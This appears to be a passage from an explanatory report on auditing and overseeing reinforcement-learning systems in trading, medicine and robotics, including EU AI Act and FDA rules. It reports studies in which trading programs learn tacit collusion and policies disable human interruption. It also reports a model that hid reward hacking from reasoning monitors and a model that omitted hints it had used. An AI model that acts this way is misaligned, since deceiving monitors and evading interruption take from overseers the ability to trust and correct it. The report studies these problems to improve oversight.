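When prices are informative, the programs learn a form of the punishment strategy in the example, trading cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. Nobody writes this threat into the code. The programs learn that cautious trading is profitable after cautious rounds and aggressive trading is profitable after aggressive ones. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial intelligence", and it requires little noise trading and many investors who ignore news about the asset. In the example, 25 extra shares raise the price by 25 cents, so if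 noise traders typically move the price by a dollar, neither trader can tell whether the other has bought more.

In noisier markets, the programs trade cautiously because of a learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program correctly estimates that aggressive trading earns $100 on average and cautious trading $95. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, and ignoring future rewards, an unlucky loss of $100 lowers the estimate for aggressive trading to $80. The program then switches to cautious trading and seldom tries aggressive trading again, so the low estimate is rarely corrected. A lucky profit of $300 would raise the estimate to $120, but the program would keep trading aggressively, and later results would bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. When all the programs make this error, they all benefit from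 the reduced competition.

| Change in the market | Effect on collusion through punishment | Effect on collusion through learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer informed traders | Increases | Increases |
| Less noise trading | Increases | Decreases |
| More weight on future profits | Increases | Little effect |

### Whether this could happen in a real market

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the law, since Dou and colleagues note that enforcement against collusion focuses on communication or shared intent. They also accept that earlier researchers might not count the learning error as collusion. But other investors get worse prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

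The simulated market is a more serious limitation. Real traders do not know an asset's exact value, and they compete with firms that use different methods and change them often. In the simulations, the market's rules and the kinds of random events never change. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the question as how the programs behave once their learning has stabilised. In a real market, conditions may change before that happens. Dou and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is easy to interpret and underlies many more advanced methods, but those methods may not behave the same way. The simulations therefore show that separate programs can learn to restrain competition, but they do not measure how often trading firms' software does so.

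Checks on orders would not detect collusion through cautious trading, because cautious orders are smaller and pass the checks more easily. The EU standard also requires each firm to monitor its own trading for manipulation, but restraint at one firm looks like ordinary prudence. A regulator that can see several firms' orders could start by examining markets where a few informed firms do most of the trading, since both forms of collusion are stronger there.

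With copies of the firms' software, the regulator could run a more direct test in a simulator. It could force one program to trade aggressively for a round and check whether the others respond aggressively and later return to cautious trading. This would reveal punishment but miss the learning error. To find the error, the regulator could make a program trade aggressively many more times and check whether it then changes its policy. Low profits from those trades would suggest that its cautious policy was justified.

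### How well firms apply the controls

Recent reviews suggest that most trading firms have the basic limits but weaker testing and documentation. The UK regulator FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls for checking orders before they reached the market. Many ran these checks on an internal server that blocked any order that broke a limit.

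Some of the firms, however, tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of market conditions or had no formal testing procedures. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on those companies' simulations. In some cases, compliance staff did not understand the controls well, or nobody was clearly responsible for them. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

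ESMA's briefing draws on a 2024 review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes several problems in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that resemble those at Knight. Some firms excluded certain types of order from their price checks, as Knight's price cap had excluded orders received before the open. Others looked at each control system separately without adding up the risk, or kept no record of which controls their annual review had covered. FINRA also found that some firms let an exchange set their financial limits, and some had inadequate procedures for returning temporarily raised limits to normal.

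These reviews are better evidence of whether firms have controls than of whether the controls work. The FCA relied on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem. None of the three regulators reports how many erroneous orders the controls stopped or missed, or gives separate results for RL systems.

FINRA recommends that firms regularly test whether their hard blocks activate when an order breaks a limit. A firm could extend this test by running a copy of its system with a deliberate fault, such as Knight's missing counter, and recording how many unwanted orders the copy sends before the limits stop them. For an RL system, the firm would also need to repeat the test after each retraining.

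## What an audit of a learned policy can establish

EU rules require trading firms to be able to replay their orders, Nasdaq keeps every version of its timer model, and Oralytics stored the data needed to replay each prompt. Such records help establish what a system did. An auditor may also want to know whether the system obeyed its rules, whether a readable summary of its policy is accurate, and why it acted as it did. Two studies from September 2026, both using small simulated tasks, found that good evidence on one of these questions often does not answer the others.

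### Checking the record itself

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight policies on each of two standard tasks, each with a different random seed. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced and earns a point per step, up to 500. In Acrobot, the policy has to swing a two-part arm up to a target height and loses a point per step, so a score of −500 means it never reached that height.

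Liu protected the logs with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes if the data change:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}\,\Vert\,\text{record}_t).$$

Each code *h* depends on the current record and the previous code, so altering an old record makes the later codes wrong. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a log, the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. An altered log would still pass this check if someone recalculated every code from the changed record onward, so an auditor also needs a copy of the final code from before the change.

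Another program replayed the recorded actions in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The results matched in all 1.1 million checks for CartPole and 1.7 million for Acrobot. A patient or a stock market can't be returned to its starting conditions, so in health support and finance a reviewer can replay the software's decision but not what happened next.

Neither check makes the behaviour easier to understand. The log of a single CartPole policy has about 98,000 steps, too many to read, and it doesn't cover situations that never arose.

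### Comparing policies through readable rules

To get a shorter description, Liu divided each of the four CartPole measurements, such as the pole's angle, into four ranges, which gives 256 possible situations. A program then went through the training log and wrote a rule, such as "in situation 57, push left", if the policy had taken that action in that situation at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. Each policy ended up with 100 to 145 rules.

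Liu measured the overlap between two sets of rules, *A* and *B*, as the number they share divided by the number of different rules in both:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two of the CartPole policies often acted differently, even though they shared 77 rules out of about 133, an overlap of 0.58, and none of their rules contradicted each other. Liu compared their choices in 10,000 new situations, half taken from each policy's own runs. They chose the same action 51.4% of the time, and always guessing the more common action would have matched 51.3% of the time. One policy balanced the pole for all 500 steps, while the other lasted only about 131. An auditor who compared only the rules might wrongly conclude that the two policies behave alike.

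The rules are too coarse to reveal such differences. Suppose two policies each push left in 70% of the states within a situation, but make their exceptions in different states. They share the rule "push left" yet choose the same action in only 40% of those states. The rules also summarise actions from training, including random exploration, whereas the comparison used the finished policies. Liu tested agreement on new situations for only one pair of policies and one way of dividing the measurements, so the result shows that rule overlap can be misleading but not how often it is.

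### Combining audited policies

Liu also merged the rules of all eight policies into a single policy. In each situation, it followed the matching rule with the highest confidence, meaning the rule that its original policy had followed most consistently. If no rule matched, it used the average of the eight networks' outputs.

In CartPole, the merged policy scored 206 points, 42 more than the policy with the best training record, but that policy happened to do badly in the tests. The eight policies averaged 331 points, and four of them reached 500. Averaging the networks' outputs at every step also scored 500, which was 294 points more than the merged policy. The merged policy had one advantage over averaging, which was that an auditor could trace almost every decision to a rule and the policy it came from.

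In Acrobot, all eight policies scored −500, and their rules conflicted in 89% of the merged policy's decisions. Its score depended on how Liu had made the rules:

| Source of the rules | Rule with highest confidence wins | Random choice among matching rules |
|---|---|---|
| Actions during training, including exploration | −443 | −187 |
| Each policy's preferred action | −142 | −234 |

When the rules came from training, choosing by confidence performed much worse than choosing at random. The finished policies always took their preferred action, so those rules described behaviour that was no longer in use. After the rules were rebuilt from preferred actions, choosing by confidence performed better than choosing at random. The logs passed their integrity checks throughout, so those checks could not have revealed the problem. Even if every part of a system has been audited, the performance of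 the whole system needs to be tested separately.

### Rules that nothing could have broken

A complete log can show that a policy never broke a rule, but sometimes no policy could have broken it. Suppose a meal cart has to get from a start point to a goal on one floor. If it enters the contaminated room, it must visit the washing station before the trip ends.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
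|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Start | Floor | Floor | Goal |
| Row 2 | Wall | Wall | Wall | Wall |
| Row 3 | Floor | Contaminated room | Floor | Washing station |

The cart cannot get past the wall, so every policy obeys the rule, even one that moves at random. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, where a rule of the form "if A happens, do B" holds automatically because A never happens.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, tests for vacuity by asking whether a run that obeyed the rules would still have obeyed them if B had been impossible. On this floor, closing the washing station makes no difference, so the duty to wash played no part in the cart's compliance. The vacuity score is the share of rule-abiding runs for which this is true:

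$$V = 1-P(\text{the run needed B}\mid\text{the run obeyed the rules}).$$

Now suppose the hospital puts a door at each end of the wall. The cart can still go straight along the top row, or it can take a lower route through the contaminated room and past the washing station. If it takes the top row on 80 of 100 trips and the lower route on the other 20, *V* is 0.8. Bacchiani also calculates the lowest *V* that any sufficiently rule-abiding policy could have. This minimum is 1 with the solid wall and 0 with the doors, because with doors a cart could take the lower route every time. Comparing *V* with the minimum separates vacuity that is unavoidable on the map from vacuity that results from what the policy learned.

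A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a cart that stays out of the contaminated room is safer than one that goes in and washes. But its log contains no evidence that it would wash if someone pushed it into the room. Bacchiani advises developers to favour policies that exercise the rule and to add tests that force the situation. Forced tests are the better choice for dangerous situations, because teaching a cart to visit contaminated rooms would create the hazard the rule addresses.

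### What the vacuity tests found

Bacchiani trained policies on small maps with three kinds of reward: the ordinary task reward, a reward at the end of each run that met the whole specification (the task and its rules), and a version of that final reward with extra credit for progress. The audit separated six kinds of result:

| Finding | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reward affected whether policies exercised a rule | Crossing a frozen lake | *V* was 0.24 higher than for comparable policies with the final reward, and 0.17 lower with the progress reward |
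| The reward made no difference | Driving a taxi | Every policy avoided the maintenance warning, so none had to make the required visit |
| Policies differed, but not because of the reward | Collecting coffee and mail | Each permitted order went unused by about half of the policies |
| The task reward conflicted with a rule | Reaching a goal without disabling human interruption | 47 of 50 policies trained on the task reward disabled it, and none of the others did |
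| Only one reward taught policies to obey | Visiting coloured squares on a 9 × 9 grid | 28 of 28 runs succeeded with the progress reward, and none with either of the others |
| The obvious test of a rule's influence was invalid | 173 published specifications | Only 631 of 4,526 parts passed the basic checks |

On the frozen lake, a policy that stepped on an activation square had to visit a reset square later. One eight-move route visited both squares, and another avoided the activation square. Both routes had the same score and complied perfectly, so only the vacuity test distinguished them.

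An office task had a rule against touching decorations. Policies trained only on the task reward, which did not include the rule, also avoided the decorations because the map had a route around them that earned just as much reward. Perfect compliance in this task is therefore not evidence that including the rule in training had any effect.

Bacchiani could calculate these scores exactly because the maps were small. Developers of a delivery robot or a car would have to estimate them from a sample of runs, and might not know whether any policy could exercise the rule.

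### Finding out why a policy acted as it did

Bacchiani proves that, when the reward depends only on meeting the specification, relaxing a rule, training again and comparing the results can fail to show whether the rule shaped the policy. A policy that always obeys the strict version also obeys the relaxed one, so it earns the highest possible reward under both. On the floor with doors, for example, the top row is a perfect route with or without the washing rule. If training with the rule produces one route and training without it produces the other, the difference may be chance.

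A comparison of policies trained on two different rules is valid only if no single policy can satisfy both. Bacchiani trained 50 policies to visit a particular square on the Frozen Lake grid and 50 to avoid it, and both groups could earn the same task reward. All 100 policies learned to follow their rule, and the two groups' movements differed far more than chance would explain. Training on a rule can therefore change behaviour measurably, but each rule needs a test that could detect its effect.

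Liu tested more directly what caused individual decisions. One program sent a coded message to another, which had to identify a hidden label. The receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message. When Liu substituted a shuffled message, it was right 50.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Nothing else changed, so the message must have caused the difference. An auditor could similarly change one blood pressure reading in a patient's record and run the AI Clinician again. This would show whether the reading affected the recommended dose, but not whether the dose was right for the patient.

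### Halt rules and dataset checks in ParallelCBF

Some audit tools can stop a faulty policy before anyone uses it. ParallelCBF, the drone-training toolkit from Ma and colleagues, has several of these alongside its safety filter:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Advance registration | Saves the training plan and pass marks, with a hash that reveals later changes |
| Watchdog | Compares measurements with set limits and halts training if one crosses its limit |
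| Failure log | Keeps recent measurements and saves them to disk after a halt |
| Dataset check | Looks for an unexpected mix of scenes, implausible actions and runs of unusual length |

Ma and colleagues tried the tools on a simple two-dimensional simulation. They collected 31,415 successful example flights from 50,000 attempts and trained a network to imitate them. The network failed to complete 85% of its test flights, the minimum they had registered beforehand, so the toolkit halted the process before the next stage of training.

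The failure log showed that the network's error on the examples had fallen quickly and then levelled off, and the dataset had passed its check, so Ma and colleagues concluded that the network was too small. A network almost 50 times as large cut the error to a tenth, but all 200 of its test flights ended outside the permitted area. The log was accurate about the error, but reducing it did not make the drone fly successfully. Ma and colleagues attribute the new failure to small mistakes that added up and took the drone into situations missing from the examples.

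None of the 200 flights ended in a collision. Ma and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the safety filter, because such a poor policy should have tested it severely. But half of the flights were in open space, and the researchers do not report how often the filter changed a command. Some flights may have avoided a collision only because the drone left the area before it came close to an obstacle.

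The tools also had faults. The first evaluation reported a collision in every flight because the simulator used the same label for hitting an obstacle and leaving the area. The saved data revealed the error by showing a drone about 141 metres from the nearest obstacle. Because of a configuration fault, one watchdog failed to halt training when the larger network began to fit its examples much better than new data. The trial shows that a registered pass mark can stop a bad policy, but not how reliably the tools catch faults. Ma and colleagues had not yet tried the tools in a realistic simulator or on a real drone.

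### When training acts on the record

A record is most useful to an auditor if training does not act on it. Liu tested the opposite in CartPole by forcing each policy to follow its own rules while it learned. The program never withdrew a rule, and because it kept updating the rules from the resulting actions, on average 68% of the evidence for the final rules came from actions that the rules had forced.

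In tests, the forcing raised the share of the policies' steps covered by the rules from 48% to 76%. But where a rule applied, it matched the network's own choice only 68% of the time, down from 89%. The four policies that had balanced the pole for all 500 steps without the forcing also did worse with it.

Google found a related problem in a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It analysed an existing training run to estimate how training on this written reasoning affects what the model writes about taking shortcuts. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

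| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Terms related to shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who counted only the mentions would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct training pressure on the reasoning caused the fall.

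This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports that OpenAI had seen the same pattern earlier. When its researchers penalised a model for its written reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's policy is to avoid training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning.

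These results show that training against a record can make the record less informative, but penalties can also improve behaviour. When Hamilton and colleagues penalised simulated spacecraft each time a safety filter intervened, the spacecraft broke speed limits far less often, even with the filter off. That penalty depended on the commands themselves, whereas a policy can avoid a penalty on written reasoning by changing the words.

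Written reasoning can be incomplete even without a penalty. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. Reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, one model checked another's logs for violations. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The cause is unknown, and in other tests the reasoning helped reviewers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. An auditor who has both the actions and the reasoning can check the actions first.

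## Legal duties of oversight, logging and change control

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will require automatic logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest. The Act covers a sepsis dosing adviser much more fully than a self-driving car or a trading algorithm, which are governed mainly by their own industries' laws. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical software that changes after approval, which matters for any reinforcement learning policy that keeps learning.

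### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Four of its articles bear most directly on oversight and records:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging over the system's lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
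| 15 | Provider | Make it accurate, robust and secure, and control feedback loops if it keeps learning |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |

The current text of *Article 12*, as copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Providers of other systems must work out which events are relevant. The log of a system that recommends doses might therefore omit the dose a doctor had planned before seeing the advice, and it would be hard to show that this broke the law.

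Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the copy of Article 26 on Springlex, a website that reproduces EU laws. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a hospital may need to keep them longer. For example, if software learns from whether patients survive for 90 days, the six-month minimum leaves about three months to investigate after the outcome is known.

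The European Commission's *Article 14* requires overseers to be able to understand the system's limits and notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. For most remote biometric identification, two competent people must also confirm each match separately. The article does not specify how many people must check the output of other systems, how quickly overseers must react, or what share of errors they must catch.

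The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce the risk as far as possible. Suppose a drug raises survival in a group of patients from 75% to 80%, but only six of the first ten patients who receive it survive. Software that learns from these results estimates survival with the drug at 60% and stops recommending it. If doctors follow the advice, no new data arrive to correct the estimate. Oralytics avoided this by giving every prompt at least a 20% chance of being sent, but a hospital could not give or withhold a drug at random outside a clinical trial.

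*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in Article 15's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. The requirement to reduce the risk from feedback loops "as far as possible" is also hard to apply, because a provider can always reduce the risk further by having the system learn less often or not at all.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

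### New dates and an exemption for older systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

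Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if a company sells one copy of a dosing adviser in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The exemption could discourage improvements, because a company that redesigns an exempt system to make it safer may have to meet all the requirements at once. It is also unclear whether a weekly policy update would count as a significant change in design, since the update changes the system's behaviour but may not change its inputs, training method or purpose.

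### A dosing adviser, a self-driving car and a trading algorithm

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A sepsis dosing adviser would normally qualify as a medical device that needs this assessment, because wrong advice could kill a patient. All four articles would then apply to it alongside medical device law.

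The 2026 amendments require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission can then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Article 26 is not among them, so the hospital's duties would remain. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical device law and change the list of product laws in Annex I, so the duties that apply to medical devices could still change.

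The four articles do not apply directly to AI covered by vehicle safety laws, which are listed separately in Section B of Annex I. The EU intends to write requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 into vehicle law "in due course". Article 26 is outside that range, so a duty to train a robotaxi company's remote staff, for instance, would have to come from other rules. Meanwhile, EU countries may allow road tests under a plan agreed with the authorities.

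The amendments also moved machinery to Section B, which affects robots like the meal cart. The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. Software that only optimises performance does not normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure would endanger people. The cart's maker therefore could not avoid the requirements just by describing the speed policy as a way to deliver hotter meals.

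The four articles do not apply to trading algorithms, because these are not products in Annex I, and Annex III covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not trading. The EU's trading rules are already in force and are more exact in some respects, such as the five-second limit for alerts.

| System | Main EU law | Do Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis dosing adviser | Medical device law and the AI Act | Yes, from 2 August 2028, with possible exceptions to the first three |
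| Self-driving car | Vehicle safety law | Not directly; matching vehicle rules are still to come |
| Trading algorithm | Financial market law | No |

### Changing medical software after approval

A medical device maker in the US usually needs the FDA's permission to make a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 amendment to the law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker describes future changes in the plan and can then make them without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

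The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts. The last column shows how an invented plan for a sepsis adviser might fill them in:

| Part of the plan | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, its frequency, and whether it is automatic | Retrain every week with the same inputs and the same 25 dose options |
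| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Test on 5,000 unseen cases; release only if at most 2% of recommendations are hazardous |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Consider whether learning from one hospital could worsen advice at another |

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, the maker of this adviser could not use the plan to extend the software's advice to children, or to let it control a drug pump without a doctor. If a new version fails its test, the maker must not release it under the plan.

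The guidance permits weekly updates in principle, because it covers automatic updates and sets no minimum interval, but testing each version properly in a week would be difficult. If the main outcome is survival after 90 days, the maker will have released 12 newer versions before the results for a policy's first patients are complete. The maker would have to rely on old records, which brings the problems of off-policy evaluation, or on a quicker measure such as blood pressure, which can improve even when survival does not.

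Frequent updates also give unacceptable versions more chances to pass the test. Suppose that one retrained version in ten is unacceptable and that the test catches 95% of those. The maker would then release an unacceptable version about once every four years with weekly updates, and about once every 50 years with quarterly ones. Reusing the same 5,000 cases increases the risk, since developers will gradually favour methods that happen to do well on them. The maker therefore needs fresh test cases. It should also compare every version with the one the FDA authorised, as well as with last week's, to detect the gradual decline that Nasdaq's weekly test could miss.

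A change control plan suits weekly learning best when results arrive within days, the range of possible actions is narrow and a fixed limit blocks the dangerous ones. For sepsis dosing, it would be more sensible for developers to retrain as often as they like but release a new version only a few times a year.

The AI Act has a similar mechanism. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider had not planned in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can therefore plan for retraining in that assessment, but would face the same shortage of test results.

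### The case against relying on an overseer

Critics of mandatory oversight argue that a person can have every power the law requires and still fail to prevent harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. Their paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and are usually built on language models, but much of the argument also applies to learned controllers.

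In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and follows the situation less closely, yet has to step in when something unusual and difficult happens. With AI agents, people also face more information than they can review and so many requests for approval that they stop reading them.

Training can reinforce the problem. If developers reward a system for winning approval, it learns to produce whatever a tired person will approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. Robot training with RLIF, which learns from an operator's interventions, has the same weakness because a dangerous action that the operator misses scores the same as a safe one.

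The decline in attention is well established, and the Tempe crash is an example of it, but the loss of skill over months or years is less certain for these systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without an experiment of its own, and some of its recent evidence comes from developers' own accounts or from people writing essays with language models. One finding is that these writers had reduced brain connectivity, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence.

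Reviews of experiments support the narrower claim that people often follow wrong advice. In *Automation bias* (2012), a systematic review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Doctors who would make a mistake in 20% of cases by themselves would therefore make one in about 25% with wrong advice. Most of the research they reviewed also found that such software improved decisions overall, so the extra errors alone do not justify banning it.

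A legal duty can also shift blame without reducing risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes an oversight framework, warns that overseers may create an illusion of control and become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. In Tempe, Uber's supervision had also failed, but it was the operator who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Whether better rules would help

The obvious reply is that the law need not stop at appointing someone. It can require training, authority, enough time and a usable screen, and the AI Act already requires some of these. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) helps to show what is missing. It argues that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, knowledge of when and how to act, and control over their own conduct. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses a further condition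 from the same theory, that overseers must also be willing to do the job well:

| Condition | Closest duty in the AI Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Ability to override and stop; authority | Whether there is enough time to use it |
| Knowledge | Understanding of limits and outputs; training | How to show that the overseer can spot an error |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias | Breaks, shift length and number of approvals |
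| Willingness | Support from the deployer | Targets that reward quick approval |

Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these duties, because a hospital could show doctors a slide about it once a year without changing how often they accept bad advice. The 2026 amendments also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which applies to trading firms as well. Organisations must support their staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

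The evidence on training is mixed. Goddard and colleagues list training and personal accountability among the measures that can reduce automation bias, along with design choices such as giving information instead of a recommendation. But in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, and that experts are affected too. Training may therefore reduce errors, but a regulator should not accept a training certificate as proof that someone will catch errors.

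Better screens are not a reliable remedy either. In the simulated sepsis ward, participants paid little extra attention to the explanations beside the advice when that advice was unsafe. Mitchell and colleagues recommend making people think before they approve, for instance by having them record their own decision before they see the software's. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A company competing for customers therefore has a reason to leave such steps out, which is an argument for making them compulsory where mistakes are serious.

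The paper also proposes measures that do not depend on an overseer's alertness at a given moment, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that overseers must not benefit from approving the output. These measures address fatigue and incentives more directly than the Act does. The paper draws them from earlier research and does not test them together.

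A law could instead require oversight to achieve certain results. To test this, a hospital could plant known errors in a dosing adviser's recommendations, block them from reaching patients, and count how many the doctors reject. If they reject 18 out of 20, the best estimate is 90%, but the true rate could be from 68% to 99%, so a useful test needs many more cases. The hospital must also count rejections of safe advice, since a doctor who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring for surveillance, and that staff may learn to score well without overseeing any better.

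The AI Act's oversight duties have not begun to apply, so there is no evidence yet on whether they reduce harm. Because older systems are exempt, researchers will be able to compare hospitals whose AI advisers must comply with hospitals whose advisers are exempt after August 2028. They would need to plant the same errors in the advice given to both groups of doctors to separate the effect of the law from that of newer software.
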